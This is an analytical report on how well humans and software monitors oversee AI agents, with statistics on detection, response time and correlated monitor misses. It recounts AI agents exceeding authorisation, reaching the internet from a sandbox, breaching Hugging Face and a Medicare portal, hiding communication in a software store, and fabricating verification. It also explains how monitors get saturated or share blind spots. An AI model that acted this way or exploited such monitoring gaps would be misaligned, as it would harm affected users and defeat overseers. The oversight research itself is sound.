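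The classifier did less well on real cases than its 89% might suggest. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which its own agents had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. It missed about 9 of them (17%), though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

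A lower miss rate would mean more false alarms. The classifier's fast first step missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but flagged 850 of 10,000 ordinary ones (8.5%). A second step, which rechecks the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 40 (0.4%) but raised the miss rate. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval of each action from a user who may not have been following the session closely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

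### What a request shows

The kind of request seems to matter as well as the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Plans and file edits come with the most informative displays, which let users see what would change.

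A one-line approval request can also leave out most of what the user is approving. For example, a request to run a set-up script names the script but doesn't show its contents, which determine what harm it can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes people's habit of approving everything automatically to requests that are both frequent and uninformative.

However, people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so the 39% shows that they engage with plans but not that they detect the harmful ones. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user has approved it.

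*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers oversee both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. An action can do harm without leaving any sign in the finished code. Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of oversight separately, so there is little evidence on whether people who review code carefully also review actions as carefully.

### Why people interrupt agents

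With experience, people approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code use, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Blockchain News's summary of the study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

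This could mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But users who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. Part of the increase in interruptions may therefore be objections that would once have been refusals. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which would go wrong more often.

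People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than preventing harm. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people stepped in to correct errors, to help an agent that couldn't load a page, or because they hadn't fully stated what they wanted. Participants sometimes realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only after watching the agent choose one. Some stopped an agent early to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo, especially if it had already made errors on the same task.

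The usage data show that people still intervene, but estimating detection from these interruptions would require knowing how many turns needed interrupting. If 2% of turns were harmful and users interrupted 9% of turns, they might have caught every harmful turn or none.

### Checking finished work

The most detailed evidence on detection comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the required test but contained a silent defect in two. The researchers had told participants that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent before handing in the work.

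The next table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Point reached | Tasks | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked more than the required test | 65 | 92% |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
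| The participant corrected it | 26 | 87% |

Participants corrected two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%.

The largest group of failures was 23 tasks in which participants checked the wrong thing. They used generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. For instance, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Running the program on ordinary charges would not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would. In five other tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

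Participants ran extra checks in 92% of these tasks, but whether they ran checks was a poor measure of whether oversight worked. Their confidence was not a much better one. In the first round of three tasks, they rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed.

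Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked slightly better. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally gave higher ratings didn't check more than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

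Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they chose better ones and understood the results more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement. The share resolved also varied between tasks, from 8% to 75%, but the improvement was still significant after allowing for those differences.

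The study is better evidence of where recognition fails than of how often it fails, so the 39% can't serve as a general detection rate. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than a good agent would produce, and people usually detect a larger share of failures when failures are common. The participants also worked on small, unfamiliar programs, and a developer might check an important program of their own more carefully.

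### When the stop comes too late or doesn't work

Wang and colleagues studied the later stages using 695 publicly documented incidents with AI systems. Two coders labelled each incident with every type of failure its sources supported, so one incident can count under several types. They also recorded whether the system acted largely on its own (high autonomy) or a person took part in each of its contributions (low autonomy).

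| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Stage in the three-stage formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | Detection |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 | Mostly avoidability |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 | Response |

In "no timely intervention" incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. Most of these 60 incidents therefore belong under avoidability, although the name suggests that people reacted too slowly. PocketOS is one of them. In another, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records without any approval step, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. A pause for approval might have helped, since nobody could have reacted in time.

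In the 42 failed interventions, someone recognised the problem but could not stop the system or transfer control. More than half involve low autonomy, including chatbots that continued sending sexual messages after users objected. The 17 high-autonomy cases, which are closer to a stop button that doesn't work, include Summer Yue's inbox and a telecommunications company's bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

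People lacked time to intervene in 9% of the agent failures in the table (60 of 695), and in 22% of those with high autonomy (54 of 242). Wang and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to agent failures in general, because the databases contain only failures that somebody made public. A database deleted in seconds probably attracts more attention than one that an employee saved. The researchers also excluded cases without actual failure or harm, so the collection, like crash records, probably leaves out many successful interventions.

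The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

The incidents show why attempts to stop an agent fail. Users often gave the agent its instructions, its limits and the order to stop through the same channel, and the agent could ignore all of them. People generally regained control from outside, by ending the program on another machine or disabling the whole product. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and complete shutdown. A company can test such controls before an emergency, and the tests would also give it a response rate, which incident databases can't provide.

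### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, agents produce more material than users can review, and users want the task finished. Users come to approve work out of habit and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they do less of the underlying work, they gradually lose the skill needed to notice mistakes.

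Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also affect the agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, the agents may get better at gaining approval from tired people, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. More such approvals would then enter the training data.

The experiments with testers and programmers fit this argument's claim that people approve too readily and trust passing tests too much. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker, because much of it comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop through training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it.

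*Looks Fine to Me* is a small test of the claim about skill. People with more experience of agentic tools were no worse at finding silent defects, but programming skill mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether using agents erodes programming skill, but any loss would probably lower detection.

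One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Outside experiments, people may wait months for such feedback or never get it, so without help they may adapt slowly.

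Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but are less optimistic than those who expect them to solve the problem. They note that people must still read and judge this material, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary. Training on people's preferences can't be relied on to correct mistakes that those people don't notice, and people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

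They conclude that developers and employers should design oversight to suit the person doing it. An agent could group related changes so that someone reviews them together, leave routine checks to software, and require explicit verification before consequential actions. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from approving quickly. They could also plant errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch.

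Fewer requests might reduce habitual approval, and reviewing a whole change gives people more to judge than a single command. However, Mitchell and colleagues drew many of these proposals from research on other kinds of automation and call for testing them with agents. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder, and recording how long employees take to review each action is a form of workplace surveillance.

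In these studies, detection varied greatly with the task, the length of the session and the feedback people had received. This variation is the best argument for designed oversight. It is also a good reason not to treat one poor detection rate as a fixed human limit, though it doesn't show that a person can reliably oversee an agent.

### Four quantities for companies to report

AI companies also use agents for their own research and engineering. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), examines how Anthropic and OpenAI check this work. After the agents have acted, an AI monitor reads records of what they did and flags any that look suspicious. Human reviewers then judge the flagged records and decide how to respond.

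The companies test their monitors with artificial records that contain harmful actions. GovAI asks them to publish four quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Share of agents' outputs that the company monitors, for each type of use | Whether the activity is visible to the monitor |
| Share of test cases that reach human review | Whether the software brings a problem to a person |
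| Share of those cases that reviewers escalate | Whether the person recognises that it needs action |
| Time between a harmful action and its detection | Whether anyone could still prevent some of the harm |

The breakdown by type of use matters because a company could monitor 99% of all outputs and still leave out its riskiest agents.

Anthropic reports the share of cases that the monitor flags. This differs from the second quantity because later filters can discard a flagged record. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 harmful test cases, a filter discards 35 of those, and reviewers escalate 45 of the remaining 60. The company could truthfully say that its monitor flags 95% of harmful cases, although reviewers escalate only 45% of them.

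OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently found suspicious. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious cases. As in the German mammography study, nobody can count the cases that both the monitor and the employees missed. Test cases avoid this problem because the company knows how many there are, but GovAI adds that they are informative only if they resemble harmful actions agents might really take.

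The list would give outsiders a much better basis for judging oversight than they have now, but it omits whether the response works after escalation. It also omits false alarms, although the share that reviewers escalate may depend on how many harmless records they have to read.

### How long it took to find out

In two incidents in 2026, the length of the delay depended heavily on which events the analyst chose as its start and end. In one, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's later timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on documents released in November and puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

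OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past activity. It emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days |
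| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff seeing it | About 1.5 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |

The fourth of GovAI's quantities would be at most 54 days here. It would leave out the following month, when OpenAI knew about the incident but the agency didn't know about it and so had no reason to repair the portal. A prompt email in August could have helped prevent later harm through the same weakness, but it would have come too late to prevent the original access.

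The other incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its agents.

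To judge whether OpenAI could have stopped that attack, an analyst would need to know how much time passed between the first visible sign and the last moment when stopping the agents would have prevented harm. The attack lasted about two days, so a review that finished within hours might have limited the damage, but one that took a week could not have. The agent in the Medicare portal case gained access in about an hour, so even a daily review would have come too late.

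## Estimating oversight of AI agents when the stages are correlated

A single study will rarely tell an organisation how well its own people oversee its agents. The organisation may have a detection rate from a test with planted errors, stopping times from a drill, and incident reports that leave out the failures people prevented. The three-stage formula can combine these figures, but the result will be wrong if the failures people detect aren't the ones they have time to stop.

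### Setting up the estimate

Suppose a company uses agents to update its customers' records and bills. It first has to decide what counts as harm, such as a wrong bill or a lost record that affects a customer. The denominator is then the number of failures that would cause this harm if nobody were watching. This includes failures whose harm people prevented, but not mistakes that an automatic test would have rejected anyway.

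A response rate can be meaningless if it leaves out prevented harms. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, with no people involved. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs. Some response followed in 34 runs, but none fully removed the error. The resulting success rate of zero doesn't show how often responses work, because the sample contained only failures, and most runs in which a response worked would have succeeded.

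Next, the company specifies the first observable sign of each failure and the last moment when someone could act to prevent the harm. That moment might be when the bill goes out for a wrong bill, or when the last backup expires for a deleted record. If it comes before the agent finishes, someone has to assess the agent's work while it is running. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone is unreliable in any case.

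The available time can depend heavily on which event counts as the first sign. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May 2026 OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment, and an OpenAI team had noticed. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July and did much of the break-in within 13 hours. If the May discovery counts as the first sign, OpenAI had 46 days to act before the attack began on 11 July, but if the break-in does, it had about 13 hours to prevent most of the damage. The company should fix the start and end of the available time before looking at what its reviewers did, so that it can't reclassify a slow response as an unavoidable harm.

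It then chooses stages whose endings it can observe, such as a person reporting the problem or the agent losing its access. If the records show only when someone raised an alarm and whether harm followed, Gaube and colleagues' division into monitoring and intervention is detailed enough.

If the company can follow the same failures from start to finish, it measures each stage among the cases that passed the previous stage, so the rates already include any correlation between stages. More often, the response rate comes from a separate test in which the organisers tell people about each failure and time their response, and this gives only the marginal rate.

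### Multiplying rates from separate tests

For an avoidable failure x, write d(x) for the chance that the person detects it and r(x) for the chance that their response would then be in time. D and R are the averages of these chances over all avoidable failures. If the two stages don't influence each other within a given case, the chance that both succeed is d(x) × r(x), and averaging over all cases gives:

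P(detected and in time) = average of d(x) × r(x) = D × R + covariance of d and r

This follows from writing d(x) as D plus a deviation and r(x) as R plus a deviation, then averaging the product d(x)r(x). The deviations average zero, so the terms that contain only one of them disappear. This leaves D × R plus the average product of the two deviations, which is the covariance. The mammography model has the same form, but with miss rates instead of success rates.

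Suppose 70% of the company's harms are avoidable. Half of the avoidable ones are obvious, such as a bulk deletion that empties a screen of records, and people detect 90% of them. The other half are subtle, such as a small error in a bill, and people detect 30%, so the average detection rate is 60%. The average rate of timely response is 50%, but the rate for each kind depends on how much time it leaves people to act.

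| | Loud failures in time | Quiet failures in time | Covariance | Detected and in time | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud failures leave less time | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.09 | 0.21 | 0.147 |
| Both kinds leave the same time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Loud failures leave more time | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.09 | 0.39 | 0.273 |

In the top row, the deletion destroys the records within minutes, while the wrong bill takes effect only at the end of the month. The share of harms prevented is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.147. In the bottom row, bulk deletions wait an hour in a queue, but small billing errors take effect almost at once. Monitoring then prevents nearly twice as many harms, although every average is the same in both rows.

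The covariance also affects where an improvement helps most. If loud failures leave less time, raising their detection rate by 0.1 adds 0.007 to effectiveness, while the same increase for quiet failures adds 0.028. A company that looked only at its average detection rate would see no difference between the two improvements.

If the company knows nothing about the correlation, it can still calculate bounds. Of 100 avoidable harms, people detect 60, and a response would be in time for 50. At most 50 harms can be in both groups, and at least 10 must be, because 60 and 50 add up to 10 more than 100. Between 0.1 and 0.5 of avoidable harms are therefore both detected and open to a timely response. Multiplying by 0.7, the share of harms that are avoidable, puts effectiveness between 0.07 and 0.35. In general, for a detection rate D and a response rate R, the lower bound for the two stages together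 is D + R − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound is the smaller of the two rates.

These bounds allow for any dependence between the stages, including within each kind of failure. Knowing the rates for each kind narrows the bounds considerably. Effectiveness is between 0.07 and 0.175 if loud failures leave less time, and between 0.245 and 0.35 if they leave more. Sorting failures into even two kinds can show whether the true figure is above or below 0.21.

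### Correlation between two detectors

Suppose the company adds a software monitor that misses none of the loud failures and 40% of the quiet ones. The person still misses 10% of the loud failures and 70% of the quiet ones. On average the software misses 20% of failures and the person misses 40%, so if their misses were independent, 8% of failures would get past both. The actual share is (0 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.14, or 14%.

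The covariance of 0.06 makes the two detectors less effective together than if they were independent, because a backup is useful when it catches what the other detector misses. Successive stages benefit from being good at the same cases, because both have to succeed on the same case.

Whether the software monitor is a backup or a stage depends on how the company uses it. It is a backup if an alarm from either the software or the person is enough, and detection is then 0.86 instead of the 0.92 expected under independence. It is a stage if the person sees only what the software flags. Both must then succeed, and detection is 0.54 instead of 0.48. The covariance of 0.06 accounts for both differences. In the second arrangement, detection is still lower than the 0.6 the person would achieve by reading everything, but few people could read everything, and a flag may make them more likely to recognise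 a problem.

A backup monitor's value also depends on how much time people have to stop the failures it detects. If its alarms work as well as the person's own detections, the monitor raises effectiveness from 0.147 to 0.272 when loud failures leave less time to respond. When loud failures leave more time, it raises effectiveness only from 0.273 to 0.330, because most of the additional failures it detects are quiet ones that people can't stop in time.

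Companies often use one AI model to check another, and the two may have the same blind spots because they share training data or parts. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers with the same kind of training fail together unless they can check the work against something outside it, such as a written specification. A reviewer from a different developer would fail more independently, but it still couldn't notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. The paper presents this as a hypothesis.

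Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express the problem through the correlation ρ between two reviewers' misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each reviewer misses 20% of failures and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The number of independent reviewers equivalent to n correlated ones is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which never exceeds two when ρ is 0.5. This formula measures how reliable the reviewers' average vote is, not how often they all miss the same failure. Ten reviewers could therefore be equivalent to fewer than two by this measure, while the share of failures that all ten miss could be 12%, 4% or some other figure.

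Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed the values behind this figure, including that 90% of an AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, so the figure illustrates the effect strong dependence would have and is not a measurement. They also point out that a human reviewer shares no software with the agent, so any remaining correlation comes from cases that are hard for both, which a list of shared parts won't reveal.

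### Whether loud failures leave less time

There is only indirect evidence for the plausible assumption, shown in the top row of the table, that fast failures are easy to notice and slow ones are hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people noticed visible failures more readily than silent defects, but the experiment didn't measure how much time people had before a defect would cause harm. In the collection of 695 AI incidents, people more often lacked time when the system acted largely on its own, and failures more often went undetected when it didn't. That pattern is consistent with a negative covariance, though incident reports don't give success rates.

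Annotations of failed agent runs weakly suggest the opposite. In one system, errors took a median of 18 steps to produce a visible failure, and an agent or tool flagged a problem in 41% of runs. In another, they took 5 steps, and an agent or tool flagged a problem in 25%. Detection was probably more common in the system with slower failures because it had a component that looked for repeated loops. This comparison covers only two systems and no human reviewers, and the number of steps to a visible failure only approximates the available time.

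For AI agents in general, the sign of the covariance between detection and timeliness is still conjecture. It may well differ between companies, because a company can delay when deletions become final, which leaves more time to respond to a failure that is easy to notice.

### When agents produce more than people can review

One operator can watch several vehicles because they rarely need help at the same time. Agents that run the same model on the same kind of task may fail at the same time, and all their alarms go to the same reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Reviewers then approve by habit, possibly long before any failure is visible. This account describes a mechanism but gives no failure rates for agents.

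Reviewers can miss many alarms even when the average number per day is within their capacity. Suppose they can read 50 alarms a day, and the agents raise 20 on each of nine days and 320 on the tenth. The average is 50 a day, but the reviewers read only 230 of the 500 alarms unless they can catch up later.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a related effect with two software guards, one of which sends a person five actions a day to review and the other five hundred. The second guard seems more careful but can lead to a worse outcome, because routine requests use up the attention the person needs to catch a dangerous one. An analyst therefore can't assume that the person's detection rate stays the same when the guard's threshold changes.

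A flood of failures tends to reduce both detection and timely response, so their covariance is positive. Suppose half of the avoidable failures come on ordinary days, when detection is 0.8 and timeliness is 0.7, and half come in a flood, when they are 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.5, but 34% of avoidable failures are detected and responded to in time. Multiplying the averages gives 30%, which is slightly pessimistic. Testing only on ordinary days would give 56%, a much larger error.

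In the Hugging Face incident, for example, people noticed a flood of activity but didn't understand it. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that so many of OpenAI's agents were using an internal software store in early July that it failed and staff had to rebuild it. The people in charge of the repair didn't know that the agents were using the store as a message board, or understand the significance of their communicating. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, similarly reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

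The best data on workload come from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the code becomes part of the product.

| Measure | Early in the study | End of the study |
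|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | baseline | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

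To use such figures in an estimate, the company needs to know which changes get careful reviews. Suppose a review with comments detects half of the harmful changes it covers and a silent approval detects none. If harmful changes are spread evenly, detection falls from 0.195 to 0.105 (0.21 × 0.5). But if reviewers choose well and half of the harmful changes are among the 21% they comment on, detection is 0.25. Choosing risky changes for careful review deliberately creates a positive covariance.

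The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise at this company, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring, since automated review may now catch some of what people used to catch. But someone has to notice a defect before reversing the change, so fewer careful reviewers might also mean fewer reversals. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects and incidents. The company also had unusually favourable conditions for using AI.

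Other studies find little visible review but differ on how much effort review takes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 analysis of popular software projects, 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents had no recorded review, although people may have inspected some without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but the time from first human review to acceptance was about 20% longer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code, so the chance of human detection at this stage is zero there.

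### Evidence that the agent wrote

A software monitor and a person may both rely on the agent's own account of what it did. If that account is wrong, they can miss the same failure for the same reason. Suppose the agent's log hides the problem in a tenth of failures, and in the rest the software misses 10% and the person 30%, independently. Both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 12.7% of failures. Multiplying their overall miss rates, 19% and 37%, would give 7%. Adding more monitors that read the same log could not bring the figure below 10%.

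Agents do write false accounts. In the 95 failed runs annotated by an AI model, 26% of the original errors were fabrications, in which an agent claimed a fact it hadn't established, or a search or check it hadn't done. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. According to the annotations, such records misled other agents in these runs, but the annotations don't measure how often people and software monitors are misled together.

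Evidence about people is weaker. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking the way agents describe their code changes to how reviewers engage with them and whether the changes are accepted. This link might exist because clear descriptions persuade people to accept bad code, or because better agents write better descriptions and better code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant asked the agent to write tests for its own code and then ran them. That can work if the person understands what the tests leave out. Otherwise, the agent can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, so faulty code passes.

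A record from outside the agent, such as the database's own log of changes, should reduce this dependence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it, but warn that an authentic record may still be incomplete. In their example, a program checked 3,413 public web addresses and may have read only part of the content at 82 of them. At 74, it stopped at exactly its own size limit. Nobody had tampered with those readings, but a reviewer who took them as complete could have missed a problem in the content the program didn't read.

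### Reviewers who see only what was flagged

If people review only the cases that software flags, they can't catch the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in a US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with AI-based review alone, and 25 did so when ordinary review continued alongside it. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. A weak AI combined with ordinary review therefore did better than a perfect one alone, partly because the AI couldn't detect some types of error. These results are based on assumed rates, not on measurements of what reviewers did.

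Some systems send a case to a human reviewer when two AI checkers disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two such checkers on 82,332 cases. One was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the other in 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The checkers agreed in 57% of the combined system's errors, and in 91% of the cases where it dangerously underestimated the risk. A person who reviewed only disagreements would never see these errors. This is direct evidence that AI checkers can share blind spots, though it comes from a single pair.

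The company can check for such misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, but needs a large sample if failures are rare. Suppose its monitor correctly flags 45 harmful actions and leaves 10,000 actions unflagged. A reviewer who never makes mistakes examines 200 of the unflagged actions and finds that one is harmful. The best estimate is that 50 harmful actions went unflagged, which gives the monitor a hit rate of 47%. But a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 275 missed actions, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 14% to 97%.

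### How uncertain the product is

When the company multiplies the stage rates, their uncertainties compound. If three rates come from separate studies and each has a relative uncertainty of 20%, the relative uncertainty of the product is about √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.35, or 35%. An estimate of 0.21 then has a range of roughly 0.14 to 0.28. If the 20% is one standard error, the true value could easily lie outside that range.

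The errors cancel out to that extent only if they are independent. If all three rates are 20% too high, their product is 73% too high, and if all three are 20% too low, it is 49% too low. A shared bias is quite likely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. People in such studies may detect more failures and respond faster than they would at work.

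Following the same cases through every stage avoids the extra uncertainty. If 70 of 100 failures lead to avoidable harms, 42 of those are detected and 21 are prevented, the estimate is 21 out of 100, with a relative standard error of 19%. Most of that error comes from the response stage, which has only 42 cases. The last stage usually has the fewest cases, so putting more effort into measuring timely response often improves the estimate most.

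A stage can look much better or worse than it is when its rate is estimated from few cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people corrected 26 of the 30 silent defects they recognised, or 87%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%. A count of zero needs particular care because it makes the product of the stages zero. If nobody responds in time to any of five detected failures, the true response rate could still be as high as 45%.

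In the company's example, not knowing the correlation creates more uncertainty than the 20% errors in the rates. Even if every average rate were exactly right, monitoring could prevent anywhere from 7% to 35% of harms. The company could report that monitoring prevents about 21% of harms if detection and timeliness are unrelated, and 15% or 27% if they are related as in the two-kind examples. It could add that errors in the rates alone make each figure uncertain by about a third. It should also give the number of cases behind each rate and say where it had to guess.

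### Drills that run from start to finish

An end-to-end drill directly checks the product of the avoidability, detection and response estimates. The organisers plant a failure in an agent's work and follow it until someone prevents the simulated harm or it is too late to act. They use a copy of the company's systems with the usual screens, permissions and workload, and reviewers must use the actual stop control.

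*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that write and check software, recommends testing with known flaws and with similar work that contains none. Some flaws should come from the AI under test and others from elsewhere. It also recommends reporting results separately for each type of flaw, with confidence intervals, because a checker can share the code-writing AI's blind spots on one type and be independent of it on another. The proposal concerns independence between AI systems, but a drill for human monitors can use the same design, and the flawless cases would give the monitors' false-alarm rate.

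A drill can also measure the covariance if the organisers don't stop when the reviewer misses a failure. Suppose they plant 100 avoidable failures. Reviewers detect 60 and stop 21 of those in time. The organisers then point out each of the other 40 at about the time a reviewer would normally have detected it, and 29 of the responses are in time. The share of responses in time is 35% for the detected failures and 73% for the missed ones, or 50% overall. The covariance is 0.21 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.09, as in the example where loud failures leave less time. People may hurry once they know about the drill, which would somewhat inflate the rate for the missed failures.

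If the drill result is well below the product of separately measured rates, the covariance may be negative, or the separate tests may have been easier than the drill. The company can tell which by recording every stage in the drill, but the drill needs enough cases. If 21 of 100 planted harms are prevented, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 30%, which includes both 14.7% and 27.3%. If 84 of 400 are prevented, the interval runs from 17% to 25% and excludes both.

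The company should weight the results by how common each kind of failure is in real work, as with the mammography trials. It should also plant some failures in bursts so that the drill tests what happens when many agents fail together. Recovery may be easier in a copy of the system than in the real one. Zhu and Cai observe that evidence on verification and recovery by agents is often incomplete or comes only from settings that can be reset.

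Drills, like other planted failures, may make people more alert than usual. After learning that one of their solutions had failed, a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the next round.
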